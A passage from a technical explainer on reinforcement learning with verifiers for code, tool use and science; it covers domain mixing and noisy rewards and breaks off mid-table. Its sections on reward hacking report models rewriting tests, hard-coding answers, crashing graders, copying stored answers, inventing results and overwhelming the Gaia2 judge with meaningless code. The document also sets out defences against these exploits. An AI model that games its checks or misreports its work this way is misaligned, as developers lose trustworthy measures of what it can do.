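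When the researchers trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. They then tried the common practice of first fine-tuning models on a stronger model's solutions. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept about 15,600 that passed the test, about 1.2% of them by cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated before, learned to cheat and did so in 96.3% of cases in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B still did not learn to cheat.

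The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a monitoring model flagged 38% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions as cheating, up from 3% before any of this training. Qwen couldn't alter the tests there, so it hard-coded answers to the visible ones in its programs.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models access to the function that tests their solutions to LeetCode programming problems. Neither the prompt nor any examples suggested changing it:

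| Model | Access to the test during training | Rate of cheating when possible | Problems solved when cheating is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |

From the start, the models tried to rewrite the test, but their first versions still contained checks that their own programs failed. They went back to attempting the problems legitimately, received little reward on the medium and hard ones, and then found a rewrite that worked. On easier problems, Llama still ended up cheating, but Phi-4-mini did not. When Wu and Tang limited how many right solutions counted in each update, both models switched to cheating sooner. Selecting very hard questions, as Z.ai did for GLM-5, may therefore make a secure evaluator more important, because legitimate attempts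 are rewarded less often.

Researchers have tried several ways to discourage a policy from using such access. Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, which kept cheating near zero and gave the best real performance. Penalties for detected cheating also worked. Instructions not to change the tests reduced cheating but badly damaged real performance. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) added a second reward, learned from demonstrations, in the same environment. The resulting policy cheated little and nearly matched one trained on the true reward, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. Wu and Tang reduced the training signal from rollouts whose internal activity resembled shortcut-taking, but Phi-4-mini still cheated 24.9% of the time.

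Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting the model's access to the tests is generally simpler. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the verifier read-only and separate from the files the policy can write. The grader can copy the finished program into a fresh sandbox and run it there with its own tests. It also needs its own copy of the question. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that cheated without fine-tuning, changed the target number in the problem file instead of the test, so protecting the test file would not have stopped it.

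The policy should not be able to read the answers either. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that one public environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another exposed the official fix in the project's version history. Its developers audited their environments before training but still made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories during the run.

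## Rewarding answers reached with the help of tools

In tool-integrated reasoning, the policy writes programs to reach a result such as a number, a phrase or a message, whereas in a coding task the program is the result. With tool use, the verifier usually judges only the result, so the policy gets a single reward of 0 or 1 for everything it did to reach it.

### A rollout with two tool calls

Suppose a question asks for the remainder when 7^2026 is divided by 1,000, and the policy can run Python in a sandbox. One rollout might go like this:

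| Step | Content | Source | Counts in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A remark that the power is too large to write out | Policy | Yes |
| 2 | `print(7^2026 % 1000)` | Policy | Yes |
| 3 | 29 | Sandbox | No |
| 4 | A remark that `^` does not mean a power in Python | Policy | Yes |
| 5 | `print(pow(7, 2026, 1000))` | Policy | Yes |
| 6 | 649 | Sandbox | No |
| 7 | The final answer, 649, in a box | Policy | Yes |

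At each call, the software pauses the policy, runs the code and adds the output to the text, and the policy continues from there. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the group that built Guru) uses a sandbox that keeps variables between calls, so later code can build on earlier results. The rollout ends when the policy answers or reaches a limit. The verifier then compares the policy's answer, 649, with the reference answer.

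The sandbox's output stays in the text that the policy reads, but developers mask it, leaving it out of the update. The update for one rollout adds up

m × A × ∇ log π(token | everything before it)

over all tokens. Here A is the rollout's advantage, ∇ log π is the change that would make the token more probable, and m is 1 for tokens the policy wrote and 0 for tool output. The policy did not choose the sandbox's tokens, so there is no decision to reinforce. Without the mask, a rewarded rollout would also train the policy to write "649" in the place where the sandbox should.

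Models can learn to invent tool output in other ways too. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model only on examples that used tools, it still wrote programs when it had no sandbox to run them in, and made up the results. Its accuracy without tools on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its responses hit the length limit. Mixing in examples without tools brought accuracy back up to 49.0%.

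Tool output can also destabilize training even when it is masked. According to Cheng and colleagues, it adds text to the context that the policy would not have written, which makes the policy more likely to generate very improbable tokens. Their training collapsed when they made four updates from each batch of rollouts, but became stable when they made only one, so that every update used fresh rollouts.

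### One reward for useful and useless calls

If three of eight rollouts answer the remainder question correctly, every unmasked token in the rollout above, including those in the faulty first call, gets an advantage of +1.29. If another rollout runs the right code at once but then copies the number wrongly, its correct call gets −0.77.

Averaging over many rollouts partly corrects this, because calls that help appear more often in successful rollouts and training therefore favours them. It doesn't correct for calls that neither help nor hurt, because the reward is the same with or without them. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, the number of calls and the length of responses both rose during training. Some of the additional calls probably helped, but an outcome reward doesn't train the policy to drop those that didn't.

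Averaging also fails if few calls help at the start. Cheng and colleagues began reinforcement learning from three stages of fine-tuning on a stronger model's tool use. After one pass through the examples, the model called tools often but with little benefit. Reinforcement learning from that point amplified this behavior and collapsed. Starting after eight passes worked. After 16 passes, the model started out more accurate, but training collapsed again, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the stronger model.

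Developers can also change how much a long rollout influences training. JetBrains trained *Mellum 2*, a 12B coding model, on a mix of tasks that included mathematics with Python and calculator tools (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026). The training gives every generated token equal weight, so a rollout with 10,000 generated tokens has ten times the influence of one with 1,000 if both have the same advantage. Rollouts with a lot of code therefore have a large influence.

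### Adding rewards for format or tool use

One way to guide the policy is to reward more than the outcome. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, give +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and add a score for the format of the tool calls:

| | Valid format | Minor faults | Invalid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +2 | +1 | 0 |
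| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 | −2 |

A wrong answer in perfect format receives the same reward as a right answer in invalid format. The researchers accept this because they start from base models that have never learned to call a tool. Early on, when nearly every answer is wrong, the format score gives the policy something to learn. Once every rollout has a valid format, the extra point cancels out under GRPO, because it raises each rollout's reward and the group average by the same amount. The researchers also provide an answer tool, which puts the final answer in a box and ends the rollout.

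Cheng and colleagues reward only the outcome. Their model already learned the format in fine-tuning, and they argue that a reward for calling tools would be hard to weight and could lead to reward hacking. The arithmetic of GRPO supports their argument. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 0.1 for using a tool, all eight answers in a group are wrong, and only one rollout runs a pointless line of code. As with tiny differences in soft scores, that rollout gets the full advantage of +2.65.

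Some tool tasks have no simple right-or-wrong outcome. In *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents*, Tencent scores search answers with a model trained on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, instead of a yes-or-no judge. This suits open-ended requests, where two answers may both be acceptable but one is more useful. Tencent thus returns to the preference scores that DeepSeek avoided for reasoning.

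### Timeouts, crashes and call limits

A rollout with tools can fail even when the policy makes no mistake. If the sandbox goes down, the policy may never get the number it needs, and the verifier receives only a missing or wrong answer.

These failures add up over many calls. Suppose 1% of calls fail for outside reasons and each failure spoils the rollout. Failures would then spoil 2% of rollouts with two calls, 18% of those with 20 calls and 72% of those with 128 calls, the maximum Cheng and colleagues allow. If all the spoiled rollouts score 0, training will push the policy away from using tools.

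Developers therefore have to treat different failures differently:

| What happens | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The policy's code raises an error | The sandbox returns the error message and the policy can try again |
| The verifier cannot score the response | JetBrains gives a reward of 0 |
| The verifier is temporarily unavailable | JetBrains repeats the check |
| The rollout exceeds the length limit | JetBrains drops it from the update |
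| The policy reaches the call limit | Cheng and colleagues score the text as it stands, so a missing answer would normally earn 0 |

Length limits are the hardest case. A rollout that reaches the limit may have been close to a solution or stuck in a loop, and dropping such rollouts means that loops go unpenalised. Kojic and colleagues partly compensate by gradually lowering the reward as a response approaches the limit. Chen and colleagues raise the limits during training from 5 turns and 16,000 tokens to 10 turns and 24,000 tokens, once the average length has stabilised.

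Dropping failed rollouts also creates a loophole if the policy can cause the failure. A wrong answer gets a negative advantage, while a rollout that crashes the verifier gets none, so crashing the verifier is better than answering wrongly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) closes this loophole by giving no credit to models that crash or stall the grader.

### Questions that need a tool

The remainder question can be answered without Python. The last three digits of the powers of 7 repeat every 20 steps, so 7^2026 ends in the same three digits as 7^6, which is 117,649. A policy that can work this out unaided can earn the reward without learning to use a tool.

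Offering a model a tool may lower its accuracy. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-Thinking a Python sandbox for 400 rollouts on BeyondAIME. It made almost no calls, yet its accuracy fell from 66.0% to 58.0%. In one counting problem, it worked without code and arrived at 2,420 / 32 = 75.625, which cannot be a count. It then called Python once, using the same wrong assumptions. Integer division removed the fraction, and the model answered 75. The trained version used code throughout its reasoning and reached the right answer, 88.

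To find fine-tuning questions on which a tool makes a difference, the researchers had a stronger model attempt each question several times with and without Python. They kept those on which its accuracy was much higher with Python. A small model fine-tuned on these questions scored 75.0% on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with 69.6% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen ones. On BeyondAIME, the difference was only 1.2 points.

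For reinforcement learning, they relied on difficulty instead. From about 20,000 problems in competition books and on puzzle sites, they removed proofs and questions without a reliably checkable answer, then kept those that a strong DeepSeek model solved fewer than six times in eight attempts. The remaining 4,325 problems appeared in training both with and without tools. A hybrid verifier checked the answers. The 30B model improved as follows:

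| Benchmark | Before, without tools | After, without tools | After, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 88.8% | 89.2% | 99.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 75.6% | 81.7% | 92.5% |
| BeyondAIME | 65.9% | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 66.1% | 72.3% | 80.3% |

The middle column separates the benefit of the tool from the benefit of training. On BeyondAIME, about 5 of the 17 points came from better reasoning without tools, and the rest appeared only when the model could run code.

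Tool use learned in mathematics also seems to help in other subjects. Chen and colleagues trained only on mathematics, with a rule-based checker. On the science test GPQA, their 7B model scored 35.6%, compared with 32.4% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size without tools. At 32B, the scores were 46.4% and 38.6%. At both sizes, the ordinary Qwen model scored lower with access to the tool than without it.

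However, all the models in that comparison that had gone through reinforcement learning had learned with tools, so some of the gain could come from practice in mathematics rather than from the tools. The 2026 recipe has the same problem outside mathematics. Its 30B model gained 8.1 points on FrontierScience and 11.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but on these tests the researchers compared it only with the untrained model without tools. These results suggest that training across several domains doesn't require a tool exercise for every science question, but they don't show how much tool practice in science would add.

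### How a policy overwhelmed the Gaia2 judge

Verifying becomes harder when the result is a set of actions. Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, asks a model to carry out everyday tasks in a simulated smartphone with apps for email, messages, calendars and shopping. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, built its verifier so that it could also supply rewards for training. It ignores actions that only read information and compares those that change something with a reference sequence:

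1. The policy must have used the same tools the same number of times as the reference sequence.
2. Each reference action needs a matching action by the policy. Fixed details, such as which email it replied to, must be identical. A judge model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, compares free text, such as the body of a message.
3. Actions that depend on others must come after them, and some must happen at the right time.
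4. The verifier accepts the rollout only if every reference action has a match.

For search questions, the only action that counts is the message giving the user the answer. The exact checks are easy to pass with only one action to match, so the reward depends almost entirely on how the judge assesses the text of that message, which the policy wrote.

When Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as a training reward, the policy learned to exploit it on these questions. It put longer and more complicated strings of code into its messages, until the judge could no longer handle them and accepted wrong answers. In their published example, the task was to find the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. The judge accepted a message in which the policy claimed to have found the contact but never named anyone. The rest of the message was a long tangle of template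 commands for looping and counting, which were never run.

The researchers added a "style" check, in which the judge also assesses how the message is written, whatever the task. This stopped the exploit in later training. They don't report the false positive rate before the change or how many good answers the new check rejected.

They also tested the verifier on 450 rollouts that people had labelled, against a simpler one that gave the same judge model all the actions and criteria at once:

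| Verifier | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Gaia2 verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |

Splitting the task into exact checks and small questions for the judge made verification far more accurate. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge, precision was still 98% but recall fell to 89%, perhaps because the team had written the instructions for Llama. However, the 450 rollouts came from various models attempting the benchmark, not from a policy trained against the verifier, so 99% precision on them doesn't rule out another exploit.

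A policy that boxes its answer to a mathematics question has much less opportunity to do this, because the judge can ignore the policy's code and reasoning and read only the boxed answer.

### Answers found instead of worked out

A policy with tools may also come across the expected answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle (2026)* describes agents that had access to files during a test. They listed a directory, opened saved results from earlier runs, read the expected answer and copied it word for word. They scored 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases, but 68.1% when the saved files and all tools were removed. Some of the drop could come from losing legitimate uses of the tools, but the agents had also passed one case that was impossible to pass honestly.

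A better judge would not help here, because the copied answer matches the reference, so accepting it isn't a false positive in the usual sense. Precision and recall therefore don't measure this problem, and a developer has to look at how the policy got its answer.

Thaman tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 for shortcuts in tasks such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The software recorded every command, and fixed rules flagged the shortcuts. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to pick out certain entries from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. It found an index with the answers in a neighbouring folder and copied them in two calls. In another task, R1-Zero invented accuracy figures for a model it had not trained.

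Rates of this behaviour ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model but learned mainly from examples, had a rate of 0.6%. This points to reinforcement learning as a cause, but the two models' training also differed in other ways.

Thaman then made shortcuts harder to take, mainly by protecting the grader's files, checking outputs more strictly and limiting which files the models could read. Across all models and tasks, the rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models could evidently solve most of the tasks without shortcuts. But all 13 models took more shortcuts on harder versions of the tasks, and o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%.

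Audits like this one examine finished models. There is less evidence about what policies learn while they train with tools. The Gaia2 report, for example, describes its incident without giving rates. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) trained 27B Qwen models on a mixture of code repair, terminal work and office tasks. When updates alternated between task types, with only one type in each, tool use began to fail and the reward collapsed, but training stayed stable when every update mixed all the types. That result is about scheduling tasks, so audits remain the main evidence on how often models take shortcuts with tools.

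## Combining four domains and their verifiers in one run

With a verifier for each domain, a developer can train on mathematics, science, code and tool use in a single run. Rewards from all four domains update the same policy, so a faulty verifier in one domain can also affect performance in the others.

### Sending each rollout to its verifier

Every question carries a label for its domain and source, along with its reference answer or tests. The label tells the software which verifier to use. It might route a batch made up of earlier examples like this:

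| Question | Label | Stored with it | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that two dice show an even total | Mathematics, competitions | 1/2 | Rule-based checker, then a judge for rejected answers |
| Why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain | Science, free-form | "Atmospheric pressure is lower" | Judge model |
| Second-largest distinct value in a list | Code | Hidden tests | Sandbox |
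| Remainder when 7^2026 is divided by 1,000 | Mathematics with Python | 649 | Rule-based checker, after a rollout with its own sandbox |

The domain alone is often not enough to choose a verifier. A rule-based checker can grade a science collection with only numerical answers, but a collection with explanations needs a judge model.

Kojic and colleagues describe a gateway that does this sorting for JetBrains's Mellum 2. The training software sends each finished rollout to the gateway, which forwards it according to the verifier type stored with the question. The sandbox, the mathematics checker and the judge run as separate services on their own cluster, so they don't take GPUs away from training, and engineers can expand whichever one is too slow.

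Verification speed matters because each update needs thousands of verdicts. Each Mellum 2 update uses 256 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the team generates about 1.5 times as many rollouts as it needs, which makes roughly 6,100 verdicts. If a judge took five seconds per verdict and worked on one at a time, the verdicts for a single update would take more than eight hours. With 200 running in parallel, they would take about two and a half minutes. The sandbox described in Tencent's *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* can run over 1,000 programs at once, in 36 programming languages. A later training stage, which adds general tasks such as translation and role-play, uses more than 30 scoring services.

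Generation also continues while the verifiers work. JetBrains puts finished rollouts in a buffer, from which the trainer takes its next batch, and allows no token from a policy more than two updates old. Rollouts get closer to that limit while they wait for a slow verifier. If the software discards late rollouts, the domain with the slowest judge loses the most data.

### When a verifier call fails

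JetBrains retries a call when the verifier is temporarily unavailable and gives a 0 only when the response itself can't be scored. Simpler software might record a 0 in both cases. With such software, if the science judge went down completely, every science group would score 0 and produce no update. The questions would be wasted, but the model wouldn't learn anything false.

A partial failure is worse. Suppose four of eight rollouts are right and the judge times out on two of those four. If the software records 0 for both, their advantage is −0.58 instead of +1.00, and training pushes the policy away from two right answers. Timeouts are also more likely on long answers, so the policy could learn to avoid long answers. If retries fail, dropping the two rollouts and averaging the rewards of the other six is safer.

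### Equal shares are not equal influence

Even if a batch contains equal numbers of mathematics and science questions, the two domains influence the policy differently when their pass rates (the share of rollouts that earn a reward) differ.

With a pass rate of p, σ is √(p(1 − p)). A share p of the rollouts has an advantage of (1 − p)/σ, and the remaining share, 1 − p, has −p/σ. Ignoring the signs, the average advantage is

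p × (1 − p)/σ + (1 − p) × p/σ = 2√(p(1 − p))

This gives a rough measure of a domain's pull on the policy. It assumes that every group contains exactly the share p of accepted answers. Real groups vary and many are unanimous, so the average over groups of eight is lower, especially on hard questions:

| Pass rate | Formula | Average over groups of eight | Without dividing by σ |
|---|---|---|---|
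| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

If mathematics has a pass rate of 0.5 and science 0.1, a science question has less than half the influence on training that a mathematics question has, in groups of eight. To balance the two domains by sampling alone, a developer would need about 2.2 science questions for every mathematics question.

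Discarding unanimous groups changes the balance between science and mathematics only if the replacements come from the same domain. About 57% of the science groups would remain, compared with 99% of the mathematics groups. If the software draws replacements from the whole mixture, science falls from 50% to 36% of the batch, and its pull relative to mathematics stays the same. If it replaces discarded science groups with other science groups, science reaches 79% of the pull of mathematics.

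JetBrains leaves out the division by σ, and the last column of the table shows that hard domains count for even less without it. The scale of the rewards also matters more. For some of JetBrains's code questions, the reward is the share of tests passed. If all the programs in a group pass between 60% and 80% of their tests, no advantage can exceed 0.2, while a right-or-wrong reward can produce one close to 1.

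*OneThinker* (2025), which trains a model on many image and video tasks, addresses this by dividing by a running average of σ for each task. Another method rescales each task's advantages to the same spread. According to *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this evens out update sizes but doesn't account for how far the policy has progressed on each task.

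### How a lenient judge changes a domain's pull

The pass rate in these formulas is the one the verifier reports, so a judge's mistakes also change how much a domain counts. Suppose 10% of science answers are right and the judge accepts all of them, plus some of the wrong ones:

| Wrong answers accepted | Reported pass rate | Pull (formula) | Average advantage of a right answer | Rewards that go to wrong answers |
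|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.60 | +3.00 | 0% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 0.70 | +2.43 | 31% |
| 20% | 28% | 0.90 | +1.60 | 64% |
| 40% | 46% | 1.00 | +1.08 | 78% |

On hard questions, a more lenient judge gives science a larger share of each update but reinforces right answers less. A 20% false-positive rate makes science's pull on the update 50% higher than it would be with a perfect judge. On easy questions, leniency reduces that pull. If 80% of answers are right, the same judge accepts 84%, and the pull falls from 0.80 to 0.73.

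Leniency can also distort methods that adjust the task mixture during training. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) gives more weight to tasks on which the policy does badly. It identifies these tasks by their rewards, because GRPO's loss can look the same for a task the policy always fails and one it always solves. If a lenient judge makes science look nearly solved, this method would shift training away from science even though the policy still needs more of it.

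### Why the size of the updates still has to be measured

An update depends on both the advantage and the gradient of the policy's token probabilities, which is the direction and size of the change that would make the tokens more likely. This gradient varies between tasks.

In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured how gradient sizes differ between tasks. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on programming, number puzzles, the MATH problems and questions about financial tables, sampling all four equally. For Qwen2.5-7B, the code gradient was up to nearly four times as large as the MATH gradient (15 times when squared), yet the reward for code was among the slowest to rise.

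Larger advantages were associated with larger gradients within a task, but tasks with the same average advantage had very different gradients. Neither pass rates nor response lengths explained the difference. The formula above can therefore help predict the effect of a change in one domain's pass rate or judge, but it can't show whether code or mathematics has more influence.

Sampling tasks in proportion to gradient size lowered average accuracy across the four tasks by 0.5 to 1.9 points in all three models, so a larger gradient didn't mean that a task should be sampled more often either.

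### Published mixtures

Developers have published quite different mixtures. The one in the last row comes from *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Fudan University and Tencent compare ways to combine domains.

| Recipe | Questions | Mathematics | Code | Science | Tool use | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-A13B | 150,000 | 33% | 33% | 17% | – | Logic 17% |
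| Guru | 92,000 | 59% | 20% | 4% | – | Logic, simulation and tables 17% |
| Mellum 2, reasoning version | 259,000 | 28% | 22% | – | 12% | Following instructions 21%, puzzles 13%, general knowledge 4% |
| Fudan and Tencent | 87,699 | 25% | 22% | 22% | 12% | Following instructions 19% |

GLM-5 gives the four domains roughly equal shares, so science and tool use get more room than in most of these mixes. Mellum 2's share for tool use is an underestimate, because some of its mathematics questions also involve calling a calculator or Python. JetBrains included few general knowledge questions because they are multiple-choice, and the team had noticed that too many of them could make the model worse at following instructions.

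Researchers seem to have based each domain's share of the training mix more on the available data and earlier work than on experiments. Science makes up only 4% of Guru because so few science questions passed the filters. The Fudan and Tencent researchers took their proportions from an earlier study, and *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) mostly followed the report on another model, Nemotron 3 Nano.

### How training in one domain affects another

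Cheng and colleagues, who developed Guru, trained Qwen2.5-7B and 32B on 3,000 questions from one domain at a time, and on all 18,000 questions from six domains together. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the training questions came from other domains, though mainly on the easier tests. In logic, table reading and simulation (predicting what a program does without running it), the models improved little without training questions from the same domain. The researchers suggest this is because the models' training before reinforcement learning had already included a lot of mathematics, code and science.

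The mixed run matched or beat the single-domain runs on most tests, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. The mixed run had six times as many questions, and the team picked each run's checkpoint by its average score over tests from all the domains.

Specialised training can still give better results in its own field. The 32B model trained on all of Guru averaged 54.2% on 17 tests, compared with 47.5% for Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained mainly on mathematics. On AIME 2024, however, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 47.5% and the Guru model 34.9%.

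Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found a much more harmful effect. After they trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 Countdown number puzzles, its average on two programming tests fell from 67.5% to 29.6%. Countdown is an unusually narrow kind of mathematics, though. Training on varied competition problems instead lowered the average only to 60.6%, and training on both sets lowered it to 64.2%. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions lost only 2.3 points after the Countdown training.

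The researchers also combined domains, using both mathematics sets wherever mathematics appears below:

| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 67.5% | 9.1% |
| Mathematics | 47.5% | 64.2% | 22.4% |
| Code | 19.2% | 74.0% | 22.6% |
| Puzzles | 29.5% | 71.4% | 62.0% |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7% | 44.9% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2% | 75.1% | 25.3% |
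| All three | 49.8% | 73.6% | 49.7% |

Performance on code fell sharply when the training mixture contained mathematics and puzzles but no code, and adding code questions prevented the drop. Performance on puzzles was highest when training used puzzles alone, so mixing can lower performance in a domain even when every domain is present.

Some of these changes may reflect how the model writes its answers more than how well it reasons. A model trained only on logic puzzles scored between 3.0% and 64.4% on MBPP, one of the two programming tests, depending on the template, which is the standard text placed around each question. A model can therefore score poorly because it no longer presents code in the expected form, even if it can still program.

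### Mixing domains or training on them in turn

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, tested whether order matters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 questions per domain, either mixed together or one domain after another:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each domain | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 69.7% |
| All domains mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% | 71.9% |
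| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 70.0% |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% | 56.3% |

The last two rows show the best and worst of the six possible orders. Mixing the domains beat even the best order on average, and developers don't have to search for that order. Training on science before mathematics was especially harmful. In runs with just those two domains, the science score was 40.8% when science came second but 25.4% when it came first.

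Format probably affects the scores here too. The science test, GPQA, offers four options, so a guess is right 25% of the time. In evaluations run during training, the untrained model scored only about 10%, which suggests that many of its answers weren't in a readable form. Mathematics training alone raised this to 19.6%, which is still worse than guessing, so the rise is weak evidence that the model learned any science.

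A short period of mathematics before the mixed training may help. In *Reasoning Curriculum*, Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, and finally on six domains together. The model averaged 61.3% with the mathematics stage and 57.7% without it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 51.5% and 47.0%. Code scores fell during the mathematics stage but recovered during the mixed one. The models that skipped the mathematics stage may also have had less training overall, so the order may not account for the whole gain.

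Developers can also train a specialist model for each domain and combine the results. According to *To Mix or To Merge*, the developers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash did this, while those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 mixed the domains. The Fudan and Tencent researchers compared mixing with two ways of combining specialists. Merging adds up the changes that training made to each specialist's weights, and distillation trains one new model to imitate them all. Their results for Qwen3-8B include:

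| Method | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 | IFBench (following instructions) | Average of 8 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 39.2% | 52.5% | 50.9% | 42.8% | 53.8% |
| Mixed training | 45.7% | 54.5% | 51.1% | 37.9% | 54.6% |
| Merging | 41.4% | 54.4% | 51.4% | 37.0% | 53.7% |
| Distillation | 37.1% | 52.2% | 51.1% | 42.8% | 53.2% |

The averages were close, but mixing was much better at mathematics and worse at following instructions. With a 4B model, merging had the highest average and mixing the lowest. Mixed training cost about 60% as much as training the five specialists, so it is cheaper for a developer who doesn't already have them.

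### Removing conflicts between updates

Mixed training can fail to help a domain when the updates from two domains oppose each other. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, compare the domains' gradients and remove the part of each that works against the other. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two domains and g₁ · g₂ is negative, they replace g₁ with

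g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

and change g₂ in the same way. Suppose a model had only two weights, and that g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Here g₁ · g₂ = −2, so the two conflict. Simply adding them gives (2, 2), which is at right angles to g₂ and so, to a first approximation, brings no progress in the second domain. The correction turns them into (2, 2) and (−0.4, 1.2), which add up to (1.6, 3.2). This sum brings as much progress in the first domain as before and some in the second.

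The team applies the correction separately to each part of the network, because two domains may conflict in one layer and agree in another. In training on mathematics and chat, this raised the overall average from 25.9 to 30.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.4 to 44.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. Rescaling the advantages within each domain, the simpler remedy described earlier, reached 41.9 with Qwen. Correcting the network as a whole reached 30.1 with Llama and 44.2 with Qwen, so working part by part added little here. It added 2.3 points when the researchers trained Llama on a third domain.

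Most of Qwen's gain was in chat, which a preference model scores. Its mathematics score rose by only 1.1 points, and Llama's fell slightly. The method may help less with a mixture of mathematics, science and code. The Fudan and Tencent researchers found that training specialist models in these three domains changed their weights in similar directions, while training on tool use changed them in a direction nearly at right angles to the others. Changes that are similar or nearly at right angles don't conflict much, so the method has little conflict to remove.

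### Separating the domain from its verifier

The experiments on transfer compare domains that differ in their verifiers as well as their subject matter. In Guru, rules checked mathematics and test runs checked code, but science depended on General-Verifier. That verifier missed about half of the right answers in Tao and colleagues' test on hard-to-verify mathematics. If it did as badly on science, a weak gain from science training could be due to right answers going unrewarded.

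Changing only the verifier can shift scores by several points. Huang and colleagues gained 3.6 points on GPQA-Diamond with a hybrid verifier. Transfer between domains can have about as large an effect. The Fudan and Tencent researchers found that mathematics training raised the GPQA-Diamond score by about 5 points, nearly as much as science training did. Mathematics training may teach much of what the test requires, or the science reward may have been too noisy for science training to produce a larger gain.

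The use of judge models can't explain every result. *When Domains Interact* used only multiple-choice questions for science, which need no judge, and still found large effects of training order. Li, Pan and colleagues also used no judge for the rewards in the training that damaged code scores.

To separate the two causes, researchers could train on the same science questions with two judges with measured error rates. They could also make a mathematics checker err as often as the science judge and see whether mathematics loses its advantage.

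## What wrong verdicts do to learning

A program can easily make a mathematics checker err as often as a science judge by flipping a fixed share of the checker's verdicts at random. Policies learn surprisingly well despite these random errors. But if the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn, training can fail even when the error rate starts low.

### How much signal random errors leave

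Errors are random when they depend only on whether an answer is right, and not on the question or on anything else in the response. Let t be the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer earns a reward with a probability equal to the false-positive rate (FP), and a right answer with a probability of 1 minus the false-negative rate (FN). One formula covers both cases:

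expected reward = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × t = FP + J × t

GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward. The constant FP is part of every rollout's expected reward and of the average, so it cancels:

expected reward − expected average = J × (t − average of t)

Suppose the verifier has a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, so J is 0.7. In the dice example, where three of eight rollouts are right, a right rollout gets an average reward of 0.9, a wrong one gets 0.2, and the group's average is 0.4625. A right rollout is therefore 0.4375 above the group's average and a wrong one is 0.2625 below it. With a perfect verifier, these distances would be 0.625 and 0.375, so the errors reduce the signal to 70% of its full size.

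Dr. GRPO and JetBrains's training stop at this point, but standard GRPO also divides by σ, which the errors change too. As Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show, the average advantage of right answers then exceeds that of wrong ones by J / σ. For large groups, this gives the following gaps:

| Share of answers that are right | No errors | FP 20%, FN 10% | FP 30%, FN 0% | FP 0%, FN 30% |
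|---|---|---|---|---|
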